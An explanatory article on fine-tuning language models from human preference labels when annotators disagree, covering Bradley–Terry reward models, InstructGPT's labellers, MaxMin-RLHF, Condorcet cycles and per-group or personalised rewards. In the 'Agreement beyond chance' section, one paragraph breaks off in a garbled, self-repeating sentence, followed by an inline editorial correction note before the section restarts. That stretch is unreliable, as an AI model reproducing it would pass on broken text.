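# Can one fine-tuned model satisfy people who disagree, and do better labels matter more than more labels?

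## How human judgements are used to fine-tune a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge of language and facts, but does not make it reliably do what a user asks.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model on a smaller set of examples or judgements to change how it answers. Many of those judgements come from people called annotators, who read two answers to the same request and record which is better. Each recorded judgement is a label. The whole method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became widely known in 2022 with ChatGPT. Annotators often agree about which answer is better, but they often disagree on political, moral and other subjective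 questions, and developers must still use the conflicting labels to shape how a model behaves.

### From demonstrations to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as having three phases. In the first, annotators write good answers to sample requests (demonstrations), and developers train the model to imitate them.

Good answers take time to write, and some are beyond the annotator's own ability. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. In the second phase, the model writes two or more answers to each request and annotators compare them. Their labels are relative, so an annotator can prefer answer A to answer B even when both are wrong. Some developers also ask how strongly the annotator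 prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that almost everyone reduces this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, discarding the strength of the preference.

The developers then use the labels to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. It is often a copy of the language model with its last layer changed, so that it puts out one number instead of text. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the annotators' choices:

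$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here x is the request, r(x,A) is the score of answer A to that request, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

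Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each label, training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, this penalty is about 0.13. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the penalty is about 2.13.

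The formula assumes that everyone's choices come from the same set of scores. Most developers fit a pooled reward model, which is a single model trained on all the labels together, with no information about who gave which. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted score for A will be about one point higher than the score for B, whether all 100 people wavered between the answers or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B.

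### Training the model on the scores

In the last phase the language model writes answers to a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\|\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

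The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a request drawn from the collection D, and y is an answer that the model writes to it.
- π_θ is the language model in training. It gives a probability to every possible answer, and θ stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- r_φ(x,y) is the reward model's score for the answer. φ stands for the reward model's own internal numbers, which stay fixed in this phase.
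- 𝔼 is the average over requests and answers, so the first term is the average score.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it stood after the demonstrations.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two are identical.
- β sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

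Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the second term, the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so its scores mean little once the fine-tuned model's answers drift far from those. The penalty also keeps the answers varied by stopping the model from settling on a single high-scoring one.

When annotators disagree, the size of β strongly affects how often the model gives the majority's answer. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A 73–27 split among annotators produces a one-point gap in reward between two answers. If the two start out equally likely, the exact solution gives the majority's answer 73% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds in favour of that answer are about 22,000 to 1. Actual training only approximates this solution,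 but a weak penalty still pushes the model towards the majority's answer, so a moderate majority among annotators can lead the model to give that answer almost every time.

Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, doesn't need a separate reward model. It uses that exact solution to express an answer's score through the ratio between the answer's probability under the new model and under the reference model. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

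### InstructGPT and its forty labellers

Companies publish little about their labels today. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of the newest models' labels comes from people and what share from other AI systems. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is older but unusually well documented.

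For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The demonstration set held about 13,000 requests. The reward model's set held about 33,000, and for each of these a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per request. The reinforcement learning phase used a further 31,000 requests without human labels.

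The labels had a large effect. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

The contractors, whom OpenAI had screened partly for agreement with its own researchers, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. A second group from the same suppliers, who were not screened and produced none of the training data, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77.3%. OpenAI also divided its labellers into five groups and repeatedly trained a reward model on four of them. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small difference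 is evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular contractors. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because every group came from the same pool.

Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

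Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers. They did not claim to have captured human values in general. The discussion in the full version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* identifies several sources of influence. Contractors made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the requests, and the company had admitted many of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

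Contractors were instructed to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person, following the instructions correctly, could therefore prefer different answers at the two stages. The researchers also suspected that asking contractors to reward humility had taught the model to hedge on simple questions with a clear answer.

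According to the paper, no system can match everyone's preferences at once, or strike trade-offs that everyone would endorse. The paper suggests training models that can take on the preferences of particular groups, or that a group could easily fine-tune or prompt for itself. It also notes that someone must decide which groups to represent, and that a model built for one group may still affect people outside it.

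To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons. A label from a second contractor could have shown where contractors disagreed, and so where a single model was unlikely to suit them all. The researchers also doubted that the average preference was always the right target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they thought developers might want to give more weight to labellers from that group.

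### Agreement beyond chance

A figure such as 73% is hard to judge alone, because two people who choose at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a statistical paper, calls it *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*

[Correction: the paragraph above broke off with a garbled sentence. Delete it and its heading; the section continues from here.]

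### Agreement beyond chance

A figure such as 73% is hard to judge alone, because two people who choose at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes as the most common index of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it equals the level expected by chance.

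Suppose two annotators independently mark 10% of items "unsafe". By chance, they will both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items and "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they will agree on 82%. If their observed agreement is also 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0. If each had marked half the items "unsafe", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

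InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when choosing between answers. If ties are ignored, chance agreement would be about 50%, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.45.

When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can also be low or even negative for two annotators who agree on nearly everything. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this the kappa paradox. A low value also doesn't show whether the annotators were careless or held different views.

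### Facts, style and contested questions

Labels look alike in a dataset, but the judgements behind them differ.

Some disagreements between annotators are factual. If one answer describes the earth as a sphere and another describes it as a plane, an annotator who prefers the second has made a mistake, which a reference book can confirm. The number of people who share the mistake is irrelevant. As Rafailov and colleagues remark, if half the population believes a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time.

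Other disagreements are about style. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. One reader likes the neat rhymes and another finds them trite. Neither is wrong, and the choice has little consequence.

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and more information would not resolve the disagreement, such as whether the state should execute murderers. Two annotators may accept the same figures on deterrence and wrongful convictions but prefer opposite answers because they weigh retribution and the risk of error differently. A model that follows the majority on such a question therefore favours one side.

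A single comparison can involve accuracy, writing quality and political values. For example, an answer about the death penalty may misstate a statistic, read well and lean towards abolition, and the annotator's one choice has to reflect all three.

InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate is weak evidence of how often labellers agree on contested questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that 7.7% of the requests used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. If the comparisons behind the agreement rate had a similar mix, those requests could account for at most 8.8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement, so most disagreements must have arisen over ordinary requests.

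More careful labelling can correct factual mistakes, but it cannot make people with different values want the same answer. Developers with a limited budget must decide how to divide it between checking labels and collecting more, and whether to train one model or several.

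## The case that one model cannot satisfy groups that disagree

Suppose annotators compare two answers, A and B, to a contested question. Seventy per cent of them belong to a group whose members choose A with probability 0.9. The other 30% belong to a group whose members choose A with probability 0.1. A developer who pools the labels will see A win this share of comparisons:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

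If 66% of labels favour A over B, the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.663. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and the KL weight β is 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective has odds of e^(0.663/0.1), or about 760 to 1, in favour of A, so the trained model gives A 99.9% of the time.

With a penalty this weak, the model would still give A 83% of the time if the first group made up 55% of annotators instead of 70%, and 96% of the time if it made up 60%.

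Pooling the labels hurts almost only the smaller group. A model trained only on that group's labels would give B almost every time. When the training objective is computed with each group's own scores instead of the pooled ones, the pooled model scores about 2.2 points lower than a model trained only on the minority's labels, and about 0.002 points lower than one trained only on the majority's.

### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

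Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, generalized this kind of example into a theorem. They divide the annotators into groups and define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences. With only two answers, this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing A, which in the example is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It would be 0 if the groups chose alike, and 1 if one always chose A and the other always chose B.

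The next step is to show that a pooled reward model learns an average. Suppose a share p of the labels favour A, and the reward model's scores imply a probability q that A wins. The average training penalty for that pair is

$$-\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q equals p. Since nobody has told the reward model which group each label came from, p is the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by how many labels each group supplied. The weights come from the labels and not from the people who will use the model. A group that makes up 30% of users but gives 5% of the labels counts for 5%.

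Chakraborty and colleagues then define a group's alignment gap. They take the model trained on that group's labels alone and the model trained on everyone's, and compare how well each does on the training objective with the group's own scores. The 2.2 points in the example are an alignment gap. The theorem gives a minimum size for it:

$$\text{Align-Gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{D^2}$$

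- u is the group in question, and η(u) is its share of the labels.
- ε is how much further group u stands from some reference group than any other group does. With only two groups, it is the diversity between them.
- β is the KL weight.
- D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that the reward model uses to describe an answer.
- λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of those features. It is large when the features vary independently and zero when some of them are redundant.
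- L_π is a constant that depends on how small the model's probabilities can get.

Under the bound, a group loses more when its preferences differ more from the others' and less when it supplies a larger share of the labels. The bound doesn't depend on the number of labels and already holds with infinitely many, so collecting more anonymous labels of the same kind can't eliminate the loss.

In the example, the second fraction measures how far each group's own value is from the pooled value. For the minority, ε(1 − η) is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the distance between 0.1 and the pooled 0.66. For the majority, it is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the distance between 0.9 and 0.66.

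The last step of the published proof squares the difference between the two sets of scores but mistakenly leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared. Correcting this lowers the minimum (from 0.56 to 0.31 for the minority) without changing how it depends on difference and share.

A more serious limitation is that the bound can be zero. If some of the reward model's features are redundant, λ_ψ is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the gap isn't negative. The bound is also zero if three groups stand equally far apart, because then no group is further out than the rest and ε is zero, however sharply they disagree. The proof requires each score to be a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem therefore shows that a loss exists under certain conditions, but gives little idea of how large the loss would be in a real system.

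### Experiments with artificial groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-2, a small early language model, using film reviews from IMDb. A simulated majority that preferred positive reviews supplied 80% of the labels, and a simulated minority that preferred short ones supplied 20%. A sentiment classifier determined the majority's choices, and text length determined the minority's. After training on the pooled reward, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

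A short, glowing review would have pleased both groups, so their wishes were compatible. The same researchers trained a single model to write such reviews by changing the training objective to favour whichever group was worst served. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pooling can neglect a minority, but no evidence that this is unavoidable with a single model.

A second experiment used preferences that actually conflicted, with GPT-4 standing in for the annotators. One group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could easily follow, and the other wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could understand. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how often the pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

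| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With only twice as many annotators on one side, the reward model was no more accurate for the other side than guessing, which would give 50%, and at 10:1 it was worse. The researchers then used these reward models to fine-tune Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original's. At 10:1, the fine-tuned model won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, but with 50 test requests, chance could explain that difference. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, although they come from an extreme case in which each simulated annotator had a single fixed wish, opposite to the other side's.

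### How strongly people care

The labels that developers train on usually record which answer an annotator chose, but not how much the choice mattered.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time but deprives poorer users of information they may need to afford college.

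Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it then brings an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but four labels in five will count against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the pupil's family income and, usually, the annotator's identity. They proved that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, a pooled reward model will rank the answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other answers.

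Borda counts don't always favour the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. The pooled reward model will score B highest, even though most annotators prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), an overview of research on voting and machine learning, lists this among the known failures of Borda counting, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. In this case, though, B is a compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of annotators rank A last.

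The result also depends on C, which hardly anybody wants. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. The 60% could also make A score highest by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would change the averages to 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooled training gives annotators this incentive to misreport.

They also found that pooling does no harm if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Inattentive annotators, or annotators with slightly different tastes, may come close to this. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because income affects opinions about one particular answer. More generally, they proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited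 data.

Average benefit is a disputable aim because it gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. A small group that cares intensely about suppressing an answer would count as much as a small group that badly needs it.

Their experiment used real human labels from a dataset published by Anthropic. For half the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to draw a harmful answer out of a model. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4% of jailbreaks. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%, but it predicted which answers people found helpful no better than chance. One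 trained on both sets did so for 25.1%. The conflict in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, but the pooled reward model was given no information that would distinguish the two cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the answer could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined. A developer can therefore find signs of conflict in a dataset without knowing who gave which label.

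### The cost to the average user

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines whether fine-tuning serves users well on average, which is a lower standard than satisfying every group.

In their analysis each person values each answer at somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(s\,(u(A)-u(B))\big)$$

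Here u(A) is how much that person values answer A, and s is how sharply people's choices follow their values. (The paper writes s as β, which is unrelated to the KL weight.) When s is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 will choose A 99% of the time, and someone who values A only 0.2 more than B will choose it 73% of the time. How consistently people choose therefore gives some information about how much they care. The distortion of a training method is the highest average value any model could achieve divided by the average value this method achieves. This ratio is calculated for the population where it is largest, and a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

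If each person supplies only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. For s = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the benefit they could have had.

The proof uses a small group with intense preferences. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With s at 5, the minority almost always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses it about 38% of the time because it has little at stake. Overall, the special answer wins almost half its comparisons, and a slight change in the size of the groups makes it exactly half. Comparisons between any two other answers are also even. The special answer therefore can't be identified from the labels, although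 its average value is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

Ordinary pooled training can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues showed that without a KL penalty its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when s is 5. With a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. In the cases that show this, annotators mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the reference model almost never gives. The scores fit those comparisons well but put the first two answers in the wrong order. Since the limit keeps the model from switching to the third answer, the model gives the worse of the other two. The construction requires the answers that annotators compare to be very different from the ones the model tends to write, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get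 when the two are similar.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion, but it still produces one model for everybody. It predicts which of two answers people would prefer, without scoring either, and trains the model to write answers that would be preferred at least half the time over those of any rival model.

These are worst cases over every possible population, and they don't show how much benefit real users lose. The lower limit for all methods also depends on each person giving only one label. With two or more labels per person, a complex method might detect the intense minority from the pattern of each person's choices, if the developer recorded which labels came from the same person.

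### Majorities that go in circles

Sometimes no set of scores can represent what majorities prefer. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. A reward model fitted to these labels gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

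This is the Condorcet paradox, and each such loop is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that, leaving ties aside, scores can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there are no cycles. The result holds for any way of turning scores into preferences, including the Bradley–Terry formula.

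How common cycles are depends on how people's rankings arise. In a simulation of three answers, with the shares of the six possible rankings drawn at random, about 6% of cases had a cycle. Liu and colleagues also proved that if at least three annotators each draw a ranking of n answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. It holds even if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits. A language model can write an enormous number of answers to any request, and Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training will fail to represent human preferences.

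That conclusion assumes that rankings are drawn at random, but opinions on political questions usually have more structure. If everybody ranks answers by how close they are to their own position on a single left–right scale, majorities can't form a cycle, because the answer closest to the middle annotator's position beats every other. Opinions that vary along several dimensions can produce cycles, but the theorem doesn't establish how often.

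A cycle may also be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, three of four answers form a cycle, but the fourth narrowly beats each of them. A developer who wants the model to give the most widely preferred answer can ignore the cycle.

Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning, which would solve the problem of cycles in the first example by giving each of the three answers a third of the time. But they also proved that when one answer beats all the others and the KL penalty is negligible, Nash learning always gives that answer, so it doesn't help a consistent minority. With the 70% and 30% groups at the start of this section's argument, it would always give A.

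### "Mission Impossible"

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument about moral judgement that doesn't depend on how developers train a reward model. In its framework, each group judges each possible action in a given situation to be either acceptable or unacceptable, and a model achieves "universal moral alignment" only if every group accepts everything it might do.

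They assume that each group's judgements are consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action in some situation, and that the model can't avoid the problem by refusing to act or giving an empty answer. They conclude that no single model can satisfy every group, and they describe this as a limit on the goal itself, which more data, larger models or better training can't remove.

The formal assumptions are too weak for that conclusion. Two groups can disagree about one action and still both accept another. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty may each object to an answer that argues the other's case, but both accept one that sets out the two cases fairly. The conclusion requires a stronger condition, that in some situation no useful answer is acceptable to everyone, and it follows immediately from that condition. The paper's discussion describes the groups' judgements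 as disjoint in this way, but its formal assumption requires only that they differ. The paper does not measure how often the stronger condition holds among real people.

Habib and colleagues then consider a case in which a model fails everyone. Suppose there are N groups, each of which fully approves of one answer, different for each group, and gives every other answer a low value e. A model that treats the groups equally by giving each favourite answer equally often has an average value to each group of

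$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,e$$

If every group needs an average of at least t to be satisfied, where t is greater than e, the model satisfies no group once N exceeds (1 − e)/(t − e). If e is 0.1 and t is 0.5, this happens with three or more groups.

The arithmetic is correct only for a model that divides its answers evenly. The paper derives the even split from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about when voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and it doesn't require an even split. If the groups differ in size, pooled training would tend to favour the largest, as in the 70%/30% example, and would leave that group satisfied.

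Their recommendations don't rely on the weaker steps in their argument. They want developers to stop looking for a single set of correct values and establish open procedures for handling disagreement. They want tests to measure how a model behaves when no answer is acceptable to everyone, and they want annotators to be able to approve several answers or veto some, instead of always picking a winner. They also suggest giving models information about the user and using specialised models for particular groups.

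### Giving the model information about the user

The MaxMin-RLHF theorem is about a reward model that receives a request and an answer, and a language model that receives only the request. Neither receives information about who is asking, so the reward model has to fit one score to the labels of different groups, and the language model gives both groups in the example the same answer.

Adding the user's group to the request removes the obstacle. A single model could then give A to members of the first group and B to members of the second, matching what each group would have got from its own model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, nor does it rule out a model that follows a view the user has stated. The result of Siththaranjan and colleagues is also about missing information, because the context is no longer hidden once the reward model receives it. Whether group membership is informative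 enough to be useful is an empirical question.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) draw a broader conclusion in *Position*, citing the MaxMin-RLHF theorem as evidence of an "alignment trilemma", in which no training method can represent diverse values, keep computation manageable and resist manipulation all at once. The theorem has no bearing on the last two, since it doesn't cover computing requirements or hostile users. *Position* also defines representing diverse values differently from the theorem. Its definition requires the reward model to estimate the population's average approval accurately, which a model could do while ignoring a minority completely.

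Chakraborty and colleagues write that a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences, but they proved only that, under their conditions, a single pooled reward leaves some group with less than it would get from a model built for it alone. That group may still be content. People who share a newspaper or a school rarely get exactly what they would have chosen for themselves, yet many are satisfied.

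Information about the user doesn't help when people object to what a model tells somebody else. A person who thinks it wrong for an assistant to explain how to obtain an abortion, or wrong for it to withhold the explanation, will still object if the assistant follows their view only in their own conversations. Information about the user also doesn't help when many people receive the same text, such as a public notice or a summary at the top of a page of search results. In both cases the groups are judging the same answer to the same request, and if no answer is acceptable to all of them, Habib and colleagues' conclusion holds however much information the model has about its users.

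## The case for a separate model or reward for each group or person

When two people want opposite answers to the same request, a developer can give each person the answer they want. Supporters of this approach argue that conflicting labels show what different users want, and that pooling the labels discards this information. Most conversations with an assistant are private, so an answer that suits one user doesn't have to suit anyone else. Training a separate model on each group's labels also removes, by definition, the loss that Chakraborty and colleagues identified.

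Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected something similar in November 2022. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Clark predicted "a fractal ecosystem of models", with as many approaches to bias as the world has ideologies. He also predicted that companies would "shapeshift" a single model to show different biases in different markets. He was forecasting this rather than recommending it, and he expected the result to be extremely messy.

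### Separate models and adapters

The simplest design is to sort the labels by group, fit a reward model to each group's labels, and fine-tune a language model on each reward. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, instead fits one reward model per user, applying the usual Bradley–Terry loss to only that user's comparisons.

A model trained on only one group's labels gets no benefit from the other groups' labels, even on arithmetic or grammar, where everyone agrees. The smallest group, which has the most to gain from a model of its own, also has the fewest labels to train it. Separate models also take up a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million personal copies would need about 14 million gigabytes.

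An adapter reduces the storage. It is a small set of extra parameters that developers train for one group while leaving the base model unchanged. In the common version, low-rank adaptation, the weights in one layer of the model form a matrix W with d rows and d columns, and the adapter for group g adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W_g = W + B_g A_g$$

B_g is a d × r matrix and A_g is r × d. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter for that layer has 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. A company can keep one copy of W in memory and load the adapter for whoever is asking. All groups share the base model's knowledge, but each adapter is trained only on its own group's labels.

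### Finding the groups from the labels

Both designs require the developer to know who belongs to which group. The developer can sort annotators by country or religion, if such categories predict what people prefer. Another option is to infer the groups from the labels with expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method that Chakraborty and colleagues used in *MaxMin-RLHF*. This requires knowing which labels came from the same annotator, but nothing else about that person. The developer chooses the number of groups, gives each group's reward model a different starting point, and then alternates between two steps.

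The expectation step holds the reward models fixed and calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to group k:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_m \pi_m\prod_j P_m(c_{ij})}$$

Here c_ij is the annotator's j-th choice, P_k(c_ij) is the probability of that choice under group k's reward model, and π_k is the estimated share of annotators in group k.

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and refits the reward models. It trains each group's model on all annotators' labels, weighting annotator i's labels by γ_ik. The new π_k is the average of γ_ik over all annotators.

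Suppose each annotator compares a short answer with a long one five times. Half the annotators chose the short answer four times, and the other half chose it once. The starting guess is two groups of equal size, one choosing short answers 70% of the time and the other 30%. For an annotator who chose the short answer four times, the probability of those choices is 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.072 in the first group and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.006 in the second, so the annotator has a 93% probability of belonging to the first group. Refitting raises that group's rate of choosing short answers to (0.93 × 4 + 0.07 × 1)/5, or 76%, and lowers the other's to 24%. The next expectation step raises the 93% probability to 97%, and after a few more rounds the rates settle at about 79% and 21%.

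If each annotator had given only one label, with half choosing the short answer, the procedure would give anyone who chose the short answer a 70% chance of belonging to the first group, and refitting would return the original 70% guess. Even with many labels per person, a bad starting guess can lead to a bad grouping. The procedure also doesn't identify what separates the groups, which may turn out to be only whether people like bullet points.

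### A reward built from shared components

Instead of assigning people to groups, a developer can score every answer on several qualities and let each person weigh them differently:

$$r_u(x,y)=w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the same K component scores φ, but each user u has their own K weights w_u. Suppose there are two components, brevity and detail, each scored from 0 to 5. Ana's weights are 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8.

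| Answer | Brevity | Detail | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| One paragraph | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One page | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The two users rank the same answers in opposite orders. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring the sentence to the page is 96% for Ana and 10% for Ben. If both gave equal numbers of labels, the sentence would win 53% of these comparisons, so a pooled reward model would give the two answers nearly equal scores even though each user has a clear preference.

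Training fits the components and everyone's weights together from the recorded choices, so nobody has to define the components in advance. For a new person, the developer freezes the components and estimates only the weights. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) got their best results with 8 or 12 components. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe one set of eight, and its descriptions included "conversational & natural", "thorough & genuine" and "empathetic & principled", which are mostly about manner rather than opinions.

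Their method, like several others, requires the weights to be positive and add up to one, so it can't represent a user who dislikes a component, only one who is indifferent to it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights. On artificial users with opposed tastes, its method predicted 89% of choices with one component. LoRe, an earlier method without negative weights, predicted 51% with one component and needed a second to reach 89%.

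*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats the weights as uncertain. The initial estimate gives all components equal weight, and each comparison revises it, so the estimate for someone who has given few labels stays close to equal.

A personalised reward model only scores answers, so a language model has to write them. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers to each request in different styles, and the user's reward model picked the highest-scoring one. This avoids fine-tuning a language model for each person, but it requires writing eight answers to deliver one.

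### Variational preference learning

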